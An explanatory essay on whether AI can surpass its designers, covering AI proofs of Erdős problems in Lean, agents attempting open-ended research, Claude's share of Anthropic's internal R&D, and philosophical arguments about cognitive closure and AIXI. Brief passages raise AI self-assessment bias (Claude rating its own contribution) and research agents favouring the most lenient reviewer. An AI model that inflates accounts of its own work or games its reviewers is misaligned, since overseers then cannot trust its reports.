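Mathematics is a harder test of whether models can go beyond what people have taught them, because a proof can settle a question that nobody had answered. Many benchmarks do not test this. FrontierMath, a very difficult problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses questions whose writers already know the answers. Even a perfect score on Tier 4, its hardest tier, would only match what mathematicians had already worked out, although few of them could solve problems from so many fields.

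Tier 4 also shows that errors in a judge can make a model look weaker than it is. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42 per cent of the original FrontierMath problems. On the corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, the model Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent in June 2026, about 10 points more than before. Some of its answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. By September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

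Epoch then built a benchmark of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had catalogued 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

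A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from permitted axioms. Most of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures. An AI system wrote the rest, and Bloom checked that those matched the original problems.

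Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
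| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successes were cheap, but Astra also made 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowered the scores, since a model may find a proof but be unable to formalise it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

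Progress since then has been fast. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by humans or machines. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

Some of OpenAI's earlier results had been easier to check than others. In February it published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that these ten advances came with Lean proofs with no missing steps.

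The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased OpenAI model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

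Lean had checked only part of this. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The small fraction withdrawn, three out of 722, reflects only the errors that somebody found and OpenAI could not repair in a few days, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

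Some of the claims would be historic if correct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which approximate solutions computers can find quickly) and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s. At release, mathematicians had not confirmed the results, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that a few results, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure.

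The confirmed results are enough to answer the question about teachers. Neither the engineers nor the people who wrote the training data could have supplied a valid Lean proof of a conjecture that had been open for decades. Lean does not check whether a result is new or important, and some problems remain open because few people have tried them. Bloom chose the problems on his list before any of them had a known solution, which largely answers that objection.

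### Research without an automatic check

Much research has no automatic checker like Lean. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

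Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more money for experiments. The authors rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

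The agents failed mainly in judgement. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors', then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets that could not have shown whether the hypotheses were right. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Another tried a few signals inside a network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

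Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later named. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, training against such reviews could bring quick progress. However, they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would be useless for selection because it gives every candidate the same verdict.

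Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced similar failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study is better evidence of which part of research was hardest for agents in mid-2026 than of how long it will stay hard.

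### Machines that build other machines

The division between engineering and judgement matters for Good's sequence, in which each machine designs the next. Agents can already do some of the engineering from start to finish. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a small raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant in 104 hours for about $12,000. The assistant scored 67.3 on the tests the agents used during development and 48.2 on tests they had not used. The version released by the model's own vendor scored 66.5 and 47.9.

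These margins are too small to show that the agents were better than the vendor's engineers, but matching them is notable. The vendor trained its version on the output of its own larger models. The agents used only public data, although stronger models had produced much of that data too. The agents also had benchmark scores to guide them, and the small model they trained almost certainly could not have done the agents' job.

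Anthropic has tried to measure how much of the work on its own models Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

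The figures come from Anthropic, and Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, every figure is too high, though a constant bias would not by itself explain such a large rise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

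The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose writing code takes half the time on a 100-hour project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55 hours, and it would still take 50 if the AI wrote code instantly, so it could never go more than twice as fast. No automatic check can replace human review of code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that this review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

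### What remains of the creator limit

AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the claim that no system exceeds its designer, at least for a single skill, because it had no human games to copy. The chess imitators and the students trained on weak labels also refute the weaker claim that a machine cannot exceed the people whose examples or judgements trained it. The Lean proofs show that a machine can also reach results that nobody had reached before. They do not show that it exceeds people collectively, because people might have been able to solve those open problems even though they had not yet done so.

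Someone who believes that machines can't become more intelligent than their builders can still say that no machine outperforms its designers at nearly everything. The rejected papers are consistent with this claim, since AI designers do open-ended research. But the claim is now a prediction that training will keep failing on tasks of this kind, and no longer follows from a principle.

The gains were broadly larger where the machine's work could be checked better. They were largest in Go and formal mathematics, where a machine can test its work exactly and easily, and smaller where it learned from a vote among weak players or from faulty labels. This comparison is not controlled, because the tasks differ in many other ways, such as how much human writing exists to learn from. It is also biased, because gains are easiest to demonstrate where there is a good check. If a machine had better judgement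 than its designers about which research to pursue, people might take years to find out.

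## Whether there are thoughts that humans cannot have

Machines have proved conjectures that people could state but not settle, and have won games that people invented. Some philosophers and scientists think that reality also has features that no human could describe or even imagine. If they are right, a machine more intelligent than people might think about those features. One could argue that nobody could build such a machine, because designers cannot plan for something they cannot conceive of. This argument assumes that there are thoughts that humans cannot have, and that a designer must be able to have any thought the machine can have.

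### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure. In his 1989 definition, quoted in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), a type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. Dogs, for example, are closed to prime numbers. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so a theory that no human can grasp may be easy for another kind of creature.

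McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He conjectures that people understand things by dividing them into elements and finding the laws by which they combine, and that this method cannot explain consciousness. He thinks the true explanation is an ordinary fact of nature, but human minds have the wrong structure to grasp it.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called this epistemic boundedness, and he considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. His argument applies equally to machines, whose bounds might be wider than ours or just different.

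Noam Chomsky divides scientific questions into problems, which are within reach of the human capacity for science, and mysteries, which are not. He considers the existence of mysteries obvious for anyone who accepts that people are biological organisms.

Being closed to something is different from lacking intelligence. In a later essay, *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn says that people are cognitively closed to what it is like to be a bat, because knowing an experience requires having had a similar one, and clever thinking cannot replace it. He also guesses that humans are about nine tenths of the way to maximum intelligence. The two claims are compatible, but the second is doubtful. He doubts that a vastly superior species would be much better than people at chess, among other things, but chess programs already beat every human player easily.

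### Wolpert's argument from evolution

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives a detailed argument that closure affects science as a whole. He observes that high abstract intelligence is extremely rare among species, while other complicated abilities, such as sight and defence against microbes, are common. The simplest explanation, he thinks, is that thinking usually costs an organism more than it gains. Gram for gram, the brain uses more energy than any other organ except the heart and the liver. His argument then has these steps:

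1. Because mental abilities are costly, natural selection does not maintain those that bring no benefit.
2. Humans evolved to live as social omnivores in the forests and savannas of Africa.
3. A complete science and mathematics requires some mental abilities that did not help with that life and were not by-products of abilities that did.
4. Therefore humans lack those abilities, and human science and mathematics can never describe all of reality.

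The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Wolpert introduces as an assumption. The history of science gives some reason to doubt it. People discovered quantum physics even though nobody needed it to hunt or to avoid lions, so abilities that evolved for other purposes can be useful far beyond them.

Wolpert raises this difficulty himself. He answers that writing, tools and culture strengthened one another and greatly enlarged the abilities people started with, but may not have added any new kind of ability. The distance from tracking animals to quantum physics might then be tiny compared with the distance that remains. This is only a possibility, because he has no way to measure the remaining distance.

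He also makes a statistical argument. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully, since none can even understand human science. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of having some property if all n previous cases had it. With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

Wolpert calls the argument crude, and it would also count against abilities that humans do have. No other species can do long division either, so the same calculation would give odds of a billion to one against humans being able to do it. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones in every relevant way, but humans are already known to differ from other species in the abilities at issue.

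### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert next considers the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement people have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as the five-symbol string "1 + 1 = 2". Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physics is written in mathematics. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert thinks it developed for purposes such as talking around a campfire after a hunt.

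Wolpert suspects that people have described the part of reality that fits into strings of symbols and taken it for the whole. Some writers consider it fortunate that the language people speak can also express logic and the laws of nature, but Wolpert finds this suspicious. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also think itself lucky to have exactly the right concepts.

Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences and computers that work with infinitely many symbols. Wolpert replies that they define and reason about these things using finite strings of symbols, which can only refer to them. This makes his claim very hard to test, because any example someone could write down would count as a thought people can have.

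The finite form also has a practical explanation. A finite creature has to finish writing a proof before it can send it to someone else to be checked. Digital computers work with finite strings for similar reasons. If finite strings cannot capture all of reality, today's AI systems have the same limitation as the people who build them, because these systems are finite programs that take in and produce finite strings.

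### What people cannot know and what they cannot conceive

Wolpert's best illustration is a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. It does not know the answers to scientific questions and cannot even conceive of what a question is. He asks whether people are likewise unable to conceive of some other idea that is as basic to understanding the world as the idea of a question.

The things people cannot conceive of are only some of the things they cannot know. Nobody will ever know how many cells were in a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago, but anyone can understand the question. Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of axioms leaves some true statements unproved, but those statements are not inconceivable either, because logicians can describe them.

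Wolpert also describes an endless series of imaginary computers, each able to solve problems that the previous one could not. The second is an ordinary computer with access to an "oracle", a device that always correctly reports whether a given program will eventually stop. People can conceive of these problems too. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, so the series gives no reason to think that people could build a machine with such powers.

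One objection is that Wolpert's essay is a finite string of English, so on his own account it may miss something that would refute it. He answers that every argument runs that risk. Mathematicians cannot use their usual axioms to prove that those axioms are free of contradictions, but they still trust their theorems. This is a fair reply to the objection, but it adds no evidence that inconceivable ideas exist.

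### The case for universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no ideas are beyond human understanding. He thinks a small change can make a system universal. For example, a set of picture signs covers only the words its inventors thought of, while an alphabet can spell words that nobody has coined yet. He argues that human minds became universal explainers in a similar way, able to understand anything that can be explained.

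Deutsch says that if a machine understood something that people could not, the difference would be either in speed and memory or in something else. People could make up for a difference in speed and memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Any other difference would mean that the world contained things people could not explain even with all the computing power they needed, and he regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, a machine could be faster than people and have a larger memory, but it could not think in a way that was impossible for them.

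McGinn would reject this last step, since he holds that a fact can be completely natural and still be beyond human minds. Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that a person can understand any explanation. That claim doesn't follow, without further argument, from the fact that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the related question of whether there is a level of ability, which Hall calls universality, at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. A mind that has not reached universality could still build another of equal intelligence, just as a copier can copy itself without designing a better copier.

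Hall begins with the evidence against universality. Chimpanzees can learn only up to a clear ceiling, and a human's understanding of the world may reach one too. Early programs designed to extend their own knowledge, such as AM and Eurisko, did well at first but then stopped making progress. There is also a theoretical reason for ceilings. To learn quickly, a system has to favour some kinds of pattern over others, and the more strongly it favours them, the fewer kinds it can learn.

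But evolution also searches for improvements, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall thinks only a general learning ability can explain why humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees. He makes a similar comparison with Neanderthals, whose technology stayed essentially the same for about 100,000 years. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because modern humans also changed their tools very slowly for most of their history.

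Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. Individuals get old, run out of time and become set in their ways, but others can replace them and try different assumptions. He sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He allows that the average individual may fall just short of universality. But a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to make a scientific community, so he concludes that machines would differ from people only in quantity.

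Science has overcome many apparent limits, but its record cannot rule out ideas that nobody can conceive of, because the record includes questions people failed to answer but not questions they failed to think of. Hall notices the same difficulty in the feeling many people have that they could learn anything. He compares this feeling to the idea that consciousness seems to be everywhere only because people are not conscious of the gaps.

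### Tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues agree with Deutsch that tools matter, but they make a more modest claim. They distinguish representational access, which is having an accurate theory of some part of the world, from imaginative access, which is being able to grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate the two.

Mathematicians can work out how many edges and corners a four-dimensional cube has, although probably none of them can picture one. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments extremely accurately, but many say they do not understand what the theory describes. In both cases people can represent something that they cannot fully imagine. McGinn's evidence that consciousness is beyond human understanding is largely that he finds it bewildering to think about. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, but people have still turned it into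 a working science.

People can also get better at imagining difficult ideas. Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. People come to understand new ideas by comparing them to familiar ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, though the idea that planets orbit the sun had once seemed absurd.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans could never understand curved space, because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The report would have been wrong. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but people came to understand curved space with mathematics, instruments and each other's help. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists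 understand it collectively.

For this reason, Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow down than to stop completely. They also say that anyone who claims we can never solve a problem must show that no possible combination of people and tools could solve it. That puts the burden of proof in the right place for a particular problem, such as consciousness, but Wolpert's claim is harder to challenge in this way because he does not name a problem.

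If AI counts as a tool, there is no clear boundary between the thoughts that people can have with the help of tools and the thoughts that they cannot have. Suppose a machine develops a theory of protein folding that fills a million pages and that no person can follow, but biologists use its predictions successfully. Boudry and colleagues could say that people have representational access to the theory, as they do to a climate model that runs on a computer. But climate scientists wrote the equations in their models and can explain what each one is for. If nobody can explain any part of the machine's theory in this way, people have access to its results, but it is misleading to say that they have had the thoughts in it.

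### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about the same issue. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems they cannot imagine.

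The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, which can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

They also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they cannot remember enough positions or search them fast enough. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

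LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that even if it were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because their memory, time and attention are finite. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

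The argument about fractions is correct, but it also applies to machines. A rule that takes the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or no has to cover about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. Writing down a typical rule of this kind would take about 10³⁰ bits, more than all the world's computers can store. Nearly all of these rules are lists without any pattern, so there is nothing in them to understand. The comparison between people and machines depends on the much smaller set of problems that do have a pattern, and we can't learn about those by counting all possible problems.

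The chess example is better evidence because machines play chess better than people do. However, it shows only a difference in performance. People understand what a winning position is, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could understand some of them. Hassabis is right about what a person could compute with unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right about what a person can do in a lifetime.

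### Running a better mind by hand

A thought experiment separates these two claims. Suppose a program is more intelligent than any human and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is within the range of common estimates for the human brain. Someone who knows no programming gets the complete instructions, with unlimited paper and pencils, and carries them out by hand at one operation per second. Reproducing one second of the program's thinking would take this person about 32 million years.

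If the person lived that long and made no mistakes, the program's output would end up on the paper. In this sense Hassabis and Deutsch are right that a person can do any computation a machine can. But the person would only have to understand the instructions for each step. The output might be a new theory of physics, and the person might not know it was about physics.

The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his version, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies. Searle's critics answered that the man is only part of a system, which might understand Chinese as a whole. This dispute doesn't affect the question of closure, because the man has not had the thought in either case. If nothing in the room understands, then computing a thought does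 not amount to having it. If the whole system understands, the thought belongs to the system and not to the man.

Dividing the work among more people would speed it up but would not help anyone understand the result. If all eight billion people shared the 10¹⁵ operations perfectly, they would finish in about 35 hours, though in practice it would take longer because many steps would have to wait for earlier ones. The work of discovering the Higgs boson was also divided among many people, but each physicist understood a part that made sense in itself, such as how a detector worked.

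Deutsch can accept that executing a program is different from understanding it, and reply that the person could instead study the program's theory one idea at a time, using paper for whatever they could not remember. This often works, because good concepts can shorten a very long calculation, much as a chess expert sees a few familiar groups where a beginner sees 32 separate pieces.

But nobody has shown that every theory can be shortened enough for one person to understand. A life of 80 years contains about 2.5 billion seconds. If a theory made sense only after ten billion steps of reasoning and had no shorter version, no one could understand it, even by following one step every second from birth. A group could divide up the steps and check them all, and each member might understand their own part, but nobody would see how the whole theory fitted together.

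A large enough gap in speed and memory can therefore amount to a difference in kind for people with human lifespans. They could not understand the theory, although each step was easy. Future people might enlarge their memories with brain implants and come to understand it. That would support Deutsch's view of what people could become, but it would not help designers who had to build the machine without implants.

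Lacking the time to work through ten billion steps is a weaker form of closure than the one Wolpert has in mind. He suspects that there are ideas humans could not have however much time they had. Doing the calculation by hand can't settle whether he is right, because a person could carry out every step of a program that had such an idea without getting any closer to having it.

### Charlesworth's theorem

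Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, proves that people cannot fully comprehend a program that answers questions exactly as they do. He asks whether human cognition could ever fully comprehend its own input and output. His test of understanding comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who remarked that a person does not really understand something until after "teaching it to a *computer*". To pass this test, people would have to write a program that accurately simulates the input and output of human cognition, and also comprehend the program.

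Charlesworth treats a person as a function that takes in numbers and gives out numbers, with questions and answers written in a numerical code. His theorem says that at least one of two things is true of any such function. Either no computer program can simulate it accurately, or there is a particular question about whether a program stops to which it cannot give the right answer. The second case follows from an argument like Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop:

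1. Suppose that a program P gives exactly the same answers as a person called Anna.
2. Build another program, D, that contains P and uses it to find out how Anna would answer the question "Does D stop or run for ever?"
3. If P answers "stops", D runs for ever. If P answers "runs for ever", D stops. If P gives any other answer or none, D runs for ever.
4. Whatever Anna does, she fails to give the right answer about D.

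If no program can simulate Anna, then by Knuth's test nobody can understand her. If a program can simulate her, there is a truth about a variant of that program that she cannot state when asked. Charlesworth concludes that in either case she cannot fully comprehend her own cognition.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Any step-by-step procedure can be carried out by a Turing machine (the Church–Turing thesis).
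- Each question and answer can be written in finitely many bits.
- Only the first answer to each question counts.
- Anna gets no outside help.

It does not assume that she never makes mistakes. This improves on attempts to apply Gödel's theorem to the mind, which require people to reason by formal rules and without error. A single contradiction in such a system would make every statement provable, including the false ones.

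The result also applies if Anna is a team of scientists, even one that includes a computer. But the limitation is very narrow. If Anna answers "runs for ever", D stops, and she may be able to watch it stop and correct herself. She can also understand why her first answer was bound to fail. Her failure to answer one question built to contradict her is therefore a weak reason for saying that she doesn't understand herself.

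Charlesworth applies the theorem to any entity, including a rock, so a superintelligent machine would have the same limitation. The theorem therefore cannot show that such a machine understands more than people do. It also does not rule out people building the program. Charlesworth says the limit holds however people obtained the simulation, and he observes that programmers often use machine learning because they do not know how to do the task themselves.

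### What a designer has to understand

The creator limit would follow from closure only if building a machine required having its thoughts. "Understanding the machine" can mean at least four different abilities: conceiving of the mechanism, predicting the outputs, understanding the outputs, and recognising that they are better than one's own. The designers of earlier machines had these to different degrees:

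| Machine | Conceived of the mechanism | Predicted the outputs | Understood the outputs | Recognised that they were better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | In part | Yes, from its results |
| AlphaGo Zero | Only the search and the training | No | In part | Yes, from its results |
| A model that proves an open conjecture in Lean | Only the network and the training | No | Sometimes, after study | Yes, from the proof checker |

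Deep Blue's programmers knew how its search worked, but training, not a programmer, set the weights in AlphaGo Zero's network. A designer therefore only has to conceive of a process that produces a machine's mechanism, and that process can be much simpler than the mechanism.

Designers do not need to predict a machine's outputs, and they usually cannot if the machine is superior to them. Someone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves in time to play the move themselves would be as good at chess as Deep Blue. If designers could always do this, they would not have built anything better than themselves.

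Building a machine does not require understanding its outputs either. Hsu could not tell Kasparov where he had gone wrong, but the machine still won the game. A designer may want to understand the outputs for other reasons, such as safety, because using a machine wisely requires it.

Recognising better outputs comes closest to being necessary for building a better machine, because something has to judge which outputs to select, although it does not have to be a person. Designers also do not have to judge every output, since a method that has worked on easier tasks may keep working on tasks they can no longer judge. They could then build a better machine without being able to confirm that it was better.

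This leaves Wolpert's case, in which a machine has an idea as far beyond people as a question is beyond a paramecium. People could still select for the idea if it had effects they could measure. Suppose it helped the machine forecast the weather, and the machine's temperature forecasts for the following week were wrong by 1 degree on average when the best human forecasters were wrong by 2. Anyone with a thermometer could confirm the improvement, so training could favour the idea.

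An idea with no measurable effects is harder to produce deliberately, because no test could select for it. It could still arise as a by-product. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and the resulting brains can also do quantum physics. Trained machines may likewise produce ideas that their training did not select for, including some that their designers cannot conceive of.

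It is less certain that anyone would notice if such thoughts existed. Wolpert suggests that people could ask their more intelligent successors, including AIs, whether there are things that humans can never conceive of. People would understand the answer "yes", but not an explanation of what those things were. They could check the machine's forecasts and proofs, and if these were consistently better than their own, they would have some reason to believe its answer. But a machine could be excellent at forecasting and still be wrong about the limits of human minds.

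## What a maximum of intelligence would be

People cannot easily tell where the limits of their own minds are, but for some tasks they can prove a limit that holds for every mind. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

Checkers has the same ceiling, because either player can force at least a draw from the opening position. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved this in 2007, after 18 years of work. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The group worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also worked forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. They could ignore most of the rest, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each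 of the opponent's moves.

The best human checkers players were already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, a long-time world champion, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995, so a perfect program could have beaten him only in the rare games when he made a losing mistake. In Go, programs beat the strongest players almost every time, so those players must be well below perfect play.

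In checkers, a draw is the best a program can do only against a perfect opponent. Against weaker players, a program that sets good traps wins more often than one that merely avoids losing, and its highest possible win rate depends on the mistakes those players make. Defining the maximum therefore requires specifying the task, including the opponent, which is much harder to do for intelligence in general.

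### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single task that includes all the others. They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The symbols mean the following:

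- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
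- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Under these weights, an agent that expects 10 generally does better.

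A toy version has only three environments, adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. Suppose the programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer). The prize is 1/2 in the first scored round, 1/4 in the second and so on.

- **Alternation (3 bits, weight 1/8).** After an unscored first move, the agent wins the prize whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time.
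- **Two coins (4 bits, weight 1/16).** The agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the prize if it is right.
- **Slide (5 bits, weight 1/32).** Resting at the bottom of a slide earns a sixteenth of the prize. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and wins that round's whole prize.

| Agent | Alternation | Two coins | Slide | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
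| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Slide expert | 0 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.026 |
| Plays all three perfectly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The slide expert always climbs, but it repeats the same action in the alternation task and always guesses that neither coin will land heads. It scores less than the agent that acts at random, because its one skill has little weight. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low too, below a simple learning program, because it can only play chess. They do not know how people would score, but suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

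Even perfect play scores only 0.167 here, because nobody can predict a fair coin and climbing takes up every other round on the slide. The full formula also lowers the maximum score because the agent is not told which environment it is in. If two environments look the same at first, but one rewards only agents that start by going left and the other only agents that start by going right, no agent can do well in both.

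### The agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. In each round it does the following:

1. It uses a form of Solomonoff induction to weigh every program that could be its environment and fits its history so far.
2. It works out the expected total reward of every possible plan, including how it would respond to each future observation.
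3. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

No computer can run AIXI. AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and finding the shortest description of an environment would require determining which shorter programs eventually stop, which no general method can do.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some computable agents nevertheless score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Such an agent could store AIXI's actions for the first k rounds in a table and do anything afterwards, because later rewards add very little to the score if k is large. But nobody has a way to work out the entries, and with ten possible observations per round, a table for 30 rounds would need about 10³⁰ of them.

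AIXI's score is an upper limit that no program can reach, but programs can get arbitrarily close to it. For every program there is therefore a better one, so by this measure there is no most intelligent machine. This result assumes no limit on a machine's memory or running time.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also defines AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It competes with programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per round. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that these proofs show never overestimate their expected reward. In each round, it runs all these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

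AIXI*tl*'s running time per round is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is only 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, a round takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running a single program. The search for proofs takes even longer. Hutter also acknowledges that AIXI*tl* may miss a program that acts well if no short enough proof justifies its actions. AIXI*tl* is therefore useful mainly as a proof that the problem has some computable solution.

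### The choice of reference machine

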